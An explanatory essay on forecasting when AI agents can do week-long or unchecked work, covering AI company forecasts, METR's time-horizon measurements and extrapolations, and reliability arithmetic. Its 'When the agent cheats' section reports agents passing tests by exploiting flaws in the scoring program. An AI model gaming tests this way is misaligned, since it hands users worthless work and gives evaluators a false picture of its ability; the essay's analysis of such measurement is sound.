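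The 2028 target doesn't require unsupervised work either. OpenAI says it wants a researcher that "can work under human supervision", so it could meet the target with people checking every result. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has made a bolder forecast that leaves little room for human help. He gives at least a 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

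### Ninety percent of the code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of the code "in three to six months", or between June and September. He added that it might be writing "essentially all of the code" within twelve months.

He didn't say whose code he meant, but the forecast was wrong for the world as a whole and seems to have been wrong even for Anthropic. That autumn, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research concluded that it hadn't come true, although he called the situation "somewhat complicated". He thought AI probably wrote most of the code that Anthropic's staff committed to shared projects, and a larger share of code such as single-use scripts.

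In June 2026, three months after the second deadline, Amodei (2026) claimed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* only that AI wrote "most of the code at major AI companies", well short of "essentially all". Still, he was right about the direction, and his forecast was much closer than Musk's forecast about cars.

Even a correct forecast would have revealed little about unsupervised work. With the shop's postcode bug from the first section, AI writes 100% of the code whether the agent asks an engineer about postcode formats before writing the fix, waits for her approval afterward, or ships the fix without asking anyone.

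AI's share of the code can also rise without people writing any less. Suppose an engineer writes 100 lines a day by hand, then starts asking an agent for another 900 lines a day of throwaway scripts she wouldn't otherwise have written. AI now produces 90% of her code, but she writes as much as before and has more to read. Greenblatt points out that Anthropic's employees reported that Claude sped them up by only 20–40% at a time when it was probably writing most of their committed code.

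### Testing Anthropic's date before it arrives

Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI is the most ambitious of the claims, but the company has stated it with varying confidence. In a 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might take much longer. In a March 2025 submission to the US government, Anthropic said it "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In a blog post about the submission, the company wrote that "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. It attributed this forecast to Amodei's essay, which had made the weaker claim.

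Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes the ability to autonomously carry out tasks that last hours, days or weeks, as a smart employee would, asking for clarification when necessary. In June 2026 he wrote that such systems were likely if AI kept improving with more computing power for "a year or two longer", or until between mid-2027 and mid-2028. That was roughly a year later than the date he had given fifteen months earlier.

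Greenblatt came up with the checkpoints mentioned in the first section. Anthropic had published almost no intermediate predictions, so in autumn 2025 he derived his own by working backwards from powerful AI arriving in March 2027.

He started from the *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI reaches roughly that level in September 2027. He judged that real systems in October 2025 were about four months behind the scenario, which put them at its June 2025. The scenario takes 27 months to get from there to powerful AI, while Anthropic's forecast left only 17. So he compressed the scenario to about 60% of its length and adjusted the details by judgement:

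| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | Starting point |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Usually completes tasks of many months, and 90% of those that take a few weeks |
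| December 2026 | Not comparable | Does virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | Not comparable | Does virtually all AI research and development |

Greenblatt expected progress to be three to four times slower. His forecast for December 2026 was close to the March 2026 row. He expected engineers to be sped up by about 1.75 times and AI to typically complete tasks of nearly a day.

OpenAI's data on human intervention make the fast schedule look wrong. Under that schedule, AI would usually complete months of engineering work by September 2026, but by then OpenAI's researchers had been stepping in on more than half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks. The data cover only OpenAI's agents, but Anthropic's would have to be extraordinarily far ahead of them to fit the schedule.

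Lifland and colleagues, however, estimated that AI was making AI progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. Greenblatt had guessed that overall progress might speed up by only about that much, or 70%, even if partial automation made engineers ten times faster. If both the estimate and the guess are right, Anthropic was much closer to the fast schedule than to Greenblatt's own. But his conversion is only a guess, and the 1.7 figure is provisional.

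Greenblatt also said in advance how he would update his forecast. If June 2026 had matched the fast schedule, he would have raised his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to about 15%, and given it a 50% chance of arriving by the start of 2031. The increase is small because he expected the final steps to be slow. He thought AI might take more than a year to go from beating a decent engineer to beating the best ones, and that going from automating engineering to powerful AI could take another one to four years.

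He had some sympathy for the objection that AI had gone from hardly doing any software engineering as an agent to doing it fairly well in eighteen months, so another eighteen might be enough to automate the rest. He conceded that the trends he was extrapolating were short, and therefore put more weight on very fast progress. But he still thought powerful AI by early 2027 was less likely than not, even if AI had fully automated engineering by the end of 2026.

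The exercise's obvious weakness is that Anthropic never agreed to the milestones. If one isn't met, the company can say it expected a later, steeper rise. It could have prevented this argument by publishing its own milestones.

### What companies know and what they sell

AI companies profit when customers and investors believe that agents will soon do more. OpenAI reused its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in a post about how customers spend more as they find more value in its products. Anthropic has just gone public, and OpenAI may follow in 2027, according to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, so investors in both companies have reason to care about the forecast dates for agents.

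But the companies also see unreleased models and records of how their own staff use them. Only OpenAI could have produced the intervention figure, and it published the figure alongside a claim of success that the figure weakens. Figures like this are more trustworthy than the headline claims they appear under.

However, inside knowledge isn't enough to determine the dates. In autumn 2025 Greenblatt knew of nobody at Anthropic except Amodei and Clark who expected powerful AI so soon, though many of their colleagues expected it only somewhat later. Seeing the next model early also helps more with predicting the next few months than with predicting 2028.

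Not all insiders' forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon are sales talk. In November 2026 Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, personally forecast broadly superhuman AI by the end of 2027, according to People Matters' *Anthropic researcher warns superhuman AI could make humans permanently unemployable by 2027*. He also put the risk that AI eventually causes human extinction at about 20% and called for slower development.

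## How does the time-horizon trend yield a date for multi-day agent work?

Forecasters outside the AI companies can't see unreleased models, so many of them start from METR's public chart, which plots each leading model's time horizon against its release date. The horizons rise from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about a working week for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Anyone can extend the line to estimate when agents will manage a task that takes a person a week, a month or a year.

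Extrapolating the trend to a date is easy, but the date depends on what METR's hours mean, how well METR can measure the longest tasks, and whether the time horizon keeps doubling at the same rate.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method. The study began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with an automatic test of success. The tasks take a person anywhere from about a second to 30 hours. One three-second task is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples alone. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing financial trades run 30 times faster.

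Next, they paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks against the clock. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person took two hours and another took eight, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8), or four hours. A single slow attempt therefore has less influence than it would on an ordinary average.

They then ran each agent about eight times on every task, marked each run as a success or a failure, and fitted a logistic curve to the results:

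*p* = σ(*β* × (ln *h* − ln *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is 50%. The 80% horizon is *h* / 4^(1/*β*). In the 2025 data, the 50% horizons were four to six times as long as the 80% horizons. A ratio of five implies a *β* of about 0.86. With that *β*, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would succeed at 80% of eight-hour tasks and about 36% of 80-hour tasks.

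Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the best models' horizons over time, which means the fitted horizons grow exponentially. They double every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

A time horizon is measured in the time tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent with a 40-hour horizon might therefore finish a "week-long" task within a day. Doing many short jobs doesn't give an agent a long horizon, because METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone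 who remembers the earlier ones.

The 50% success rate that defines a horizon is also an average across tasks, and an agent may always succeed at some tasks of that length and always fail at others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Running an agent again on a task it has failed will therefore often help little.

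### The readings and their revisions

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a new version with 228 tasks. It more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. These are some of the 50% horizons from that version, with a later reading for Claude Opus 4.6 that Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
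|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

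GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% between the two versions of the task set, and the horizons of two GPT-4 releases fell by 35% and 57%, although the models themselves had not changed. Because older models scored lower and newer ones higher, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models.

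"Seven months" and "three months" can both be fair descriptions of the doubling time in METR's January data, because they cover different periods. The choice of benchmark also matters. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, they got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks.

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it had applied regularization, a technique that discourages a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered its estimate of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 14.5 hours to 12.

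By then METR was running out of sufficiently hard tasks. It needs many tasks that an agent fails in order to find the task length at which the agent's success rate falls to 50%. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR staff member, describes a set with 19 software tasks of more than eight hours, 14 of which Opus 4.6 solved at least some of the time. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the expanded suite "nearly saturated". When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it put the model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

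On 20 November METR published TH2, an update with much longer tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. Drawing on reporting by The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR also added more open-ended tasks, and models remained weaker on those that require judgement (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

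A doubling time of 3.6 months is longer than the 2.9 months (89 days) in January's data. That could mean progress has slowed, but METR has changed the tasks again, and the last change moved the doubling time by almost as much.

A rough check supports the new figure. Kwa and colleagues put o3's horizon at 110 minutes in April 2025. If Astra's was 40 hours when OpenAI began to release it in September 2026, horizons grew 22-fold in 505 days, or 4.4 doublings at about 3.7 months each. Under the original seven-month trend, Astra's horizon would have been about ten hours.

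### From a horizon to a date

An extrapolation needs a target, a starting point and a doubling time. The wait is:

months = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

One possible target is a 40-hour working week at 80% success. METR's 80% horizon for Mythos Preview in May 2026 was 3 hours 6 minutes. The target is 12.9 times as long, which is 3.7 doublings. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, agents would reach the target in about 13 months, in June 2027. If it doubles every seven months, they would take about 26 months and reach it in July 2028.

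A forecaster could instead start from Astra's reading of about a week. If that is a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures usually are, then agents have already reached 40 hours at 50% success. Dividing by five, the typical ratio of 50% to 80% horizons in the 2025 data, gives an 80% horizon of eight hours. But the ratio varies a lot. When METR first measured Opus 4.6, its 50% horizon was 14.5 hours and its 80% horizon was only about an hour, a ratio of nearly 14.

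| Starting point | Growth still needed | Date at 3.6 months per doubling | Date at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 80% horizon of 3.1 hours | 12.9 times | June 2027 | July 2028 |
| Astra, 80% horizon of 8 hours (ratio of 5) | 5 times | May 2027 | January 2028 |
| Astra, 80% horizon of 2.9 hours (ratio of 14) | 14 times | October 2027 | November 2028 |
| Astra, if 50% success is enough | None | Already reached | Already reached |

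The third row is probably too pessimistic, because it would mean that Astra was no better than Mythos Preview at this success rate. Even without that row, the dates for 80% success range from May 2027 to July 2028. Lowering the success rate to 50% brings the date forward to September 2026.

Requiring more than 80% success would make all the dates later. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

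Measurement error can move the date as much as the doubling time does. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, a factor of 13, or 3.7 doublings. That equals the gap between Mythos Preview and the 40-hour target. Two forecasts that differed only in starting from opposite ends of that interval would give dates 13 months apart at the fast pace and 26 months apart at the slow one.

Starting from the fitted line is safer than starting from the newest record. A model that sets a record is probably good, but its measured horizon is also more likely than most to be too high by chance. Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the slope than in any single horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models' horizons in the same direction and so affects the slope less. Estimating the slope takes several models, though, and METR has only a few measurements from 2026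 near the top of the scale.

An early forecast made with this method was too late. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and got a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The 50% horizon in September 2026 is 40 hours, which is only 2.1 doublings short of a month. Agents would reach a month in April 2027 if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, or in November 2027 if progress immediately slowed to its old pace of seven months per doubling. Both dates are before the earliest date in the forecast.

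People at METR also underestimated AI progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* argues that, after Opus 4.6's results in February, it was no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. The November reading suggests this was right.

### Whose week is it?

METR's human times come from people who are new to the task. Its contractors get the same instructions as the agent and have to work out unfamiliar code, as a freelancer or a new employee would. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a small set of real jobs from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times.

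A company that wants an agent to replace a week of its senior engineer's time should expect to wait longer than the headline date. If contractors also took 5 to 18 times as long as experienced employees on longer tasks, a job that takes an employee 40 hours would take a contractor 200 to 720 hours. The agents' time horizon would need another 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, which adds 8 to 15 months at the fast pace.

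Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of people from its own circles. The contractors were indeed atypical, since most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. The useful sample was also smaller than it looks, because only 286 of the 558 attempts at tasks longer than about a minute succeeded, and the human times exclude the failures.

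But an error that affects all the tasks equally wouldn't change the doubling time. If every human time were ten times too long, the true horizons would all be a tenth as long as reported. The forecast dates would then be 3.3 doublings later, or about a year at the current pace. Witkin's objection is a good reason to distrust a precise date, but it doesn't show that the horizons aren't growing exponentially.

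An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious, and the longest tasks have the weakest data. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the other 26. Across the whole suite, Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of human times as expert estimates. If the experts estimated 40 hours for tasks that really take 20, the horizon at that level would be one doubling too high, even if the shorter times were exactly right.

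Real work also differs from METR's tidy, self-contained tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that extrapolating METR's chart greatly overstates how long a research task agents can do inside companies. This difference would be a problem even if METR had timed every task perfectly.

### When the agent cheats

Agents sometimes pass a test without doing the work, for example by exploiting a flaw in the program that scores them. METR uses software and human reviewers to search its runs for such cases, and corrects the scores.

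METR's estimate of the 50% time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model it evaluated in June 2026, depended mostly on how it scored cheating. The horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust. The two figures are at least 4.6 doublings apart, which is 17 months of progress at the current rate.

No score is obviously correct for a run in which the agent cheated. Marking the run as a failure can underestimate the agent's ability, since it might have solved the task honestly if it hadn't found the shortcut, while marking it as a success credits the agent with work it didn't do. A customer would prefer the lower estimate, which counts cheating as failure, because code that passes the tests without fixing the bug is worthless to them. A forecaster who wants to know what the model could do if it tried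 might reasonably prefer an estimate between the two.

The upper figure is also far longer than any of the tasks used to estimate it, the longest of which took about 30 hours. If an agent appears to pass nearly every task, the fitted curve doesn't fall to 50% until well past the longest one. The horizon then depends on the assumed shape of the curve, and there are no results at that length to check it against.

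### Are all doublings equally hard?

Extrapolating the chart to 40 hours assumes that going from 10 hours to 20 is about as big a step as going from one hour to two. Nguyen and Fithian tested a version of this assumption using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated how hard each task was for AI from the pattern of successes and failures, then compared that difficulty with how long the task takes a human.

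In fitting its curve, METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. METR found that this mostly holds, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rises. A 30-minute task is only slightly harder for AI than a 3-minute one, so going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones is much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour ones, although both are tenfold increases. When METR let the curve bend to fit this pattern, it predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight version did.

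They don't dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart, and their finding doesn't overturn it. When they plotted their own estimates of each model's underlying ability, rescaled to match METR's, the points were almost identical. The chart seems to be a good record of how fast AI is improving at these tasks. The problem is with the hours marked on its axis, because converting a level of ability into hours requires knowing how hard tasks of that length are.

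Time Horizon 1.1 had no tasks above about 30 hours, so it couldn't show how difficulty changes with length beyond that point. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty could level off again on longer tasks, or climb more steeply. If, hypothetically, the two doublings from 10 to 40 hours were each twice as hard as earlier ones, the 13-month wait from Mythos Preview's 80% horizon would grow to about 20 months. If difficulty didn't rise at all between 10 and 40 hours, the wait would be only six months. METR's longer tasks should help to settle this if there are enough of them and their human times are reliable.

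The date also depends on the assumed shape of the success curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares METR's logistic curve with one in which success decays exponentially as human time increases. On the paper's mathematical problems, the two curves ranked the models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. But with exponential decay, the 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon. That would put Astra's 80% horizon at nearly 13 hours instead of eight, and bring the 40-hour date forward from May 2027 to about the start of March. The paper treats horizons as summaries of results on one benchmark and cautions against reading them as constants of the model.

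*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* takes the doubt further, arguing that no measure of AI capability has equal steps the way the Celsius scale does, where each degree is the same amount of warming. If so, nobody can say whether AI "itself" is improving exponentially. A forecaster can still predict when an agent will pass a set of week-long tasks, as long as time horizons keep growing as steadily as they have so far.

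### The case for a slowdown

Much of the recent improvement in coding and maths has come from reinforcement learning, in which a developer has a model attempt problems and trains it to repeat what worked. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the January update, argues that the fast pace is temporary because it depends on how quickly companies increase the computing power they use for this training.

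Reinforcement learning began as a small part of the training budget, so companies could increase spending on it much faster than their total spending. As a made-up example, suppose it takes 10% of a company's training compute and grows tenfold a year, while the total grows 3.5-fold. Its share rises to 29% after one year and 82% after two. After that, it can grow only about as fast as the total. The post forecast that horizons would return to a seven-month doubling time in 2026 or 2027 as companies approached this limit.

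Readers of the post saw a possible early sign in the 50% and 80% horizons, which had always risen together. After o3, the 80% horizons seemed to return to their earlier, slower trend while the 50% horizons shot up. The readers suspected that noise had inflated the latest 50% measurements. That was reasonable when Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about an hour, but Mythos Preview's was three times as long a few months later, so the 80% horizon has since jumped too.

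The slowdown hasn't shown up in METR's figures. The doubling time of 3.6 months in November is almost the same as the 3.5 months the post gave for the fast period. Its author allowed for a slowdown as late as 2027, so the forecast could still come true, but the part about 2026 looks wrong.

The fast period may also have been limited to some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer. AI progress on work without such checks may never have sped up, and it could stay slow while METR's measured time horizons keep rising.

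### The case for a line that bends upward

A better model can help build the next one, which would make the time horizon double faster. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the speedup to AI.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes the feedback in three steps. Better models do more research work, this work increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The second step is doubtful because researchers also need computing power for experiments, which AI labour can't replace. He thinks a doubling of speed rules out the strongest claim, that a shortage of computing power would cancel the benefit almost immediately, though the shortage could still become the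 limit later. He expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did before, but regards runaway acceleration after that as "far from inevitable".

METR's historical data don't favour faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that a simple exponential fitted much better than a hyperbolic curve, which would reach infinity at a finite date. However, those models came out before AI was doing much AI research, so they are weak evidence about what happens once it does.

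For week-long tasks, the shape of the curve makes surprisingly little difference. These dates all start from an 80% horizon of eight hours in September 2026:

| Pace after September 2026 | 40-hour tasks | 2,000-hour tasks (a working year) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | April 2027 | May 2028 |
| Every doubling takes 3.6 months | May 2027 | January 2029 |
| Doublings slow to 7 months from January 2027 | September 2027 | January 2031 |

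The dates projected under the fastest and slowest assumptions differ by five months for a week of work and by more than two and a half years for a year of work. Taken literally, the first row implies an infinite horizon by September 2029, because all future doublings together take only 36 months. Forecasters who agree about 2027 can therefore disagree completely about 2030. They would learn more about the week-long date from a better measurement of the 80% horizon than from settling the argument about acceleration.

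## How reliable must an agent be to work unchecked, and how fast does reliability improve?

The dates in the previous section are for agents that succeed half the time, or four times in five. If one in five of an agent's fixes breaks a shop's payment page, the shop can't let the agent ship its work without someone reading it first, however long the tasks it can attempt. Engineers measure higher reliability in nines, and each additional nine means a tenfold cut in the failure rate. A 90% success rate is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three.

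### When it pays to skip the check

Suppose that checking a result costs *c*, and that a failure costs *L* more if nobody catches it than if a reviewer does. If the agent fails with probability *f*, skipping the check saves *c* every time and loses *f* × *L* on average. Skipping therefore pays only when:

*f* < *c* / *L*

Suppose an engineer spends $30 of her time reviewing each fix, and a bad fix that goes live costs the shop $3,000 in lost orders. Then *c*/*L* is 1%, so the shop should keep reviewing the agent's work until it succeeds more than 99% of the time. If a bad fix costs only $300, the threshold is 90%. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own. That is right if a failure costs $3,000, but if it costs $100, failures lose the shop an average of $10 per fix,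 which is less than the $30 cost of a review.

The cheaper checks are, the more reliable an agent must be to work without them. If better software let the engineer review a fix for $3, the shop should keep reviewing until the agent reached 99.9% reliability. A careless reviewer has the opposite effect. At the original price, if she catches only half the bad fixes, her review is worth half as much, and the shop can drop it at 98%.

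The rule requires an accurate estimate of *L*, but *L* varies from one failure to the next. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic. In an invented example, 99 of 100 failures cost $100 each and the other costs $1 million. The average is about $10,100, so the agent needs a 99.7% success rate to justify skipping a $30 check. But a company that looked at its first 50 failures would probably see only the $100 kind, and might conclude that a 70% success rate was enough.

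Longer tasks usually cost more to check, and their failures cost more too. If both costs rise in proportion, an agent must be as reliable on long tasks as on short ones to work unchecked, but it succeeds less often on long tasks. Companies should therefore be able to stop checking short tasks well before they can stop checking long ones.

### The march of nines

Karpathy explained his "march of nines" to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said a demo that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and "every single nine is the same amount of work". He wasn't sure of the number, but he thought Tesla had got through two or three nines in his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months.

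This is an engineer's impression, and he offered no data for it. If he is right, agents will seem to stall even while their developers progress at a constant rate. Going from 99% to 99.9% reliability would take as much work as going from 90% to 99%, but it would prevent only 0.9 failures per hundred tasks instead of nine.

Patel objected that self-driving took so long partly because engineers had to build basic perception and common sense, which language models already have. Moving an agent into a new line of work might then be more like taking a working driverless car to a new city. Karpathy replied that he didn't know how much of this the models already have, since they still have many gaps.

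Karpathy thinks the harm from a mistake in production code can be "almost unbounded", for example if it leaks millions of people's Social Security numbers, whereas mistakes in casual programming often don't matter. In the rule above, *L* is therefore enormous for some code and close to zero for the rest. Patel pointed out that a coding agent would write seven human years' worth of code in much less than seven years, so even one catastrophic mistake in that much code could mean frequent catastrophes.

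### How small errors add up

If an agent has an independent chance *e* of making a fatal error at each step, its chance of completing *n* steps is:

(1 − *e*)^*n*

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will usually fail at a 100-step job. To finish such a job 99% of the time, it can make only about one error per 10,000 steps. The AI researcher Yann LeCun used this arithmetic to argue that language models were a dead end.

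*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the same formula for the number of steps an agent can complete with a 50% chance of success. The result is ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *e*), where *e* is the error rate per step. At 99% accuracy per step, that is 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is 693. This improvement in accuracy would look trivial on a test of short tasks, but it makes the job an agent can complete half the time ten times as long.

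They then tested whether models behave as the formula assumes. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, and at every turn they named a word and asked the model to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Almost all the models got the first step right nearly every time, but when they weren't allowed to reason before answering, even the best of the first group tested fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

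The error rate rose as the task went on, partly because the models were influenced by their own mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors later. This happened even with larger models, but not with models trained to reason before answering.

Reasoning also helped models do more in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. If errors are independent and any one of them ruins the result, those figures imply about one error per 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one per 2,000 for Claude Sonnet 4. But these steps only involve looking up words and adding small numbers, which is much easier to get right than a step in a real job, such as deciding which of two customer records is out of date.

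### The half-life of an agent

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, therefore counted minutes instead, using the time a skilled person would need. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute is the same however far it has got. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive isotope:

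success rate = 2^(−*t* / *h*)

Here *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, or half-life. Doubling the task's length squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, so an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two days' work by repeating itself.

If an agent's 50% horizon is *h*, its horizon at success rate *p* is *h* × ln *p* / ln 0.5. Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon of 16 hours gives about 5 hours at 80%, 14 minutes at 99% and 1.4 minutes at 99.9%. Even GPT-6 Astra, with a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, would reach 99% only on tasks of 35 minutes or less.

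Each further nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten, so agents need another 3.3 doublings to get back to the same task length. That takes 12 months if horizons double every 3.6 months, and 23 months if they double every seven. The 23-month figure is within the range Karpathy recalled from Tesla. The match may be a coincidence, but the model could explain the march of nines, because if the hazard rate halves on a fixed schedule, every tenfold cut takes the same time.

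Ord tested his curve on METR's data from early 2025. It fitted roughly as well as METR's curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 0.25 times its 50% horizon, which is close enough to the 0.32 his curve predicts, given the noise in the data. The ratio for Mythos Preview is 0.19 or less, which is further from the prediction.

Human success rates didn't fit the constant hazard rate model. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time at tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard rate, their success rate would fall to 25% at three hours and less than 1% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20% at 12 hours. (Ord gives a prediction of 6.25% for 12 hours, which doesn't follow from his formula.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data mixed strong and weak performers.

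### Three curves and their dates

By February 2026, Ord had changed his mind, concluding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably have no constant half-life. He was persuaded by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found a falling hazard rate for every model. Survival analysis with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate rise or fall during a task, replaced Ord's earlier model.

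With a falling hazard rate, agents succeed more often than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, but less often on shorter tasks, because more of the failures come early. This is a disadvantage for unchecked work, which needs high success rates and so would start with short tasks.

The table compares the half-life model with two curves, a logistic (the kind METR uses) and a Weibull. Both curves pass through Mythos Preview's measured horizons of 16 hours at 50% success and 3.1 hours at 80%. The dates are projected from May 2026 and show when agents would complete eight-hour tasks 99% of the time if the curves keep their shape.

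| Curve | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon | Eight-hour tasks at 99%, doubling every 3.6 months | Eight-hour tasks at 99%, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 14 minutes | 1.4 minutes | November 2027 | May 2029 |
| Logistic | 4 minutes | 16 seconds | June 2028 | May 2030 |
| Weibull | 2 minutes | 4 seconds | September 2028 | December 2030 |

The choice of curve moves the date by ten months at the fast pace and 19 months at the slow one. At the fast pace, adding another nine of reliability takes about 12 months on the half-life curve, 14 on the logistic and 17 on the Weibull. An agent that could do a day's work at 99.9% reliability would therefore arrive between late 2028 and early 2030 at the fast pace, or between 2031 and 2033 at the slow one.

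These ranges are probably too narrow. The Weibull and logistic curves give similar results here because both have to match the 80% figure. Ord reports that in Hamilton's fits to the full data, the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic curve's. The logistic curve fits slightly better overall, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the fit. He calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

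### Why nobody has measured a 99% horizon

More data near 99% would settle which curve is right, but collecting it is hard. Thomas Kwa of METR estimates that it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, which is more than Time Horizon 1.1 contained in total.

The calculation used earlier for driverless cars' death rates also applies to testing an agent's reliability. An agent with 99% reliability has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of passing 300 tasks in a row, so it takes about 300 straight successes to show with 95% confidence that an agent is more than 99% reliable. Showing that it is more than 99.9% reliable takes about 3,000.

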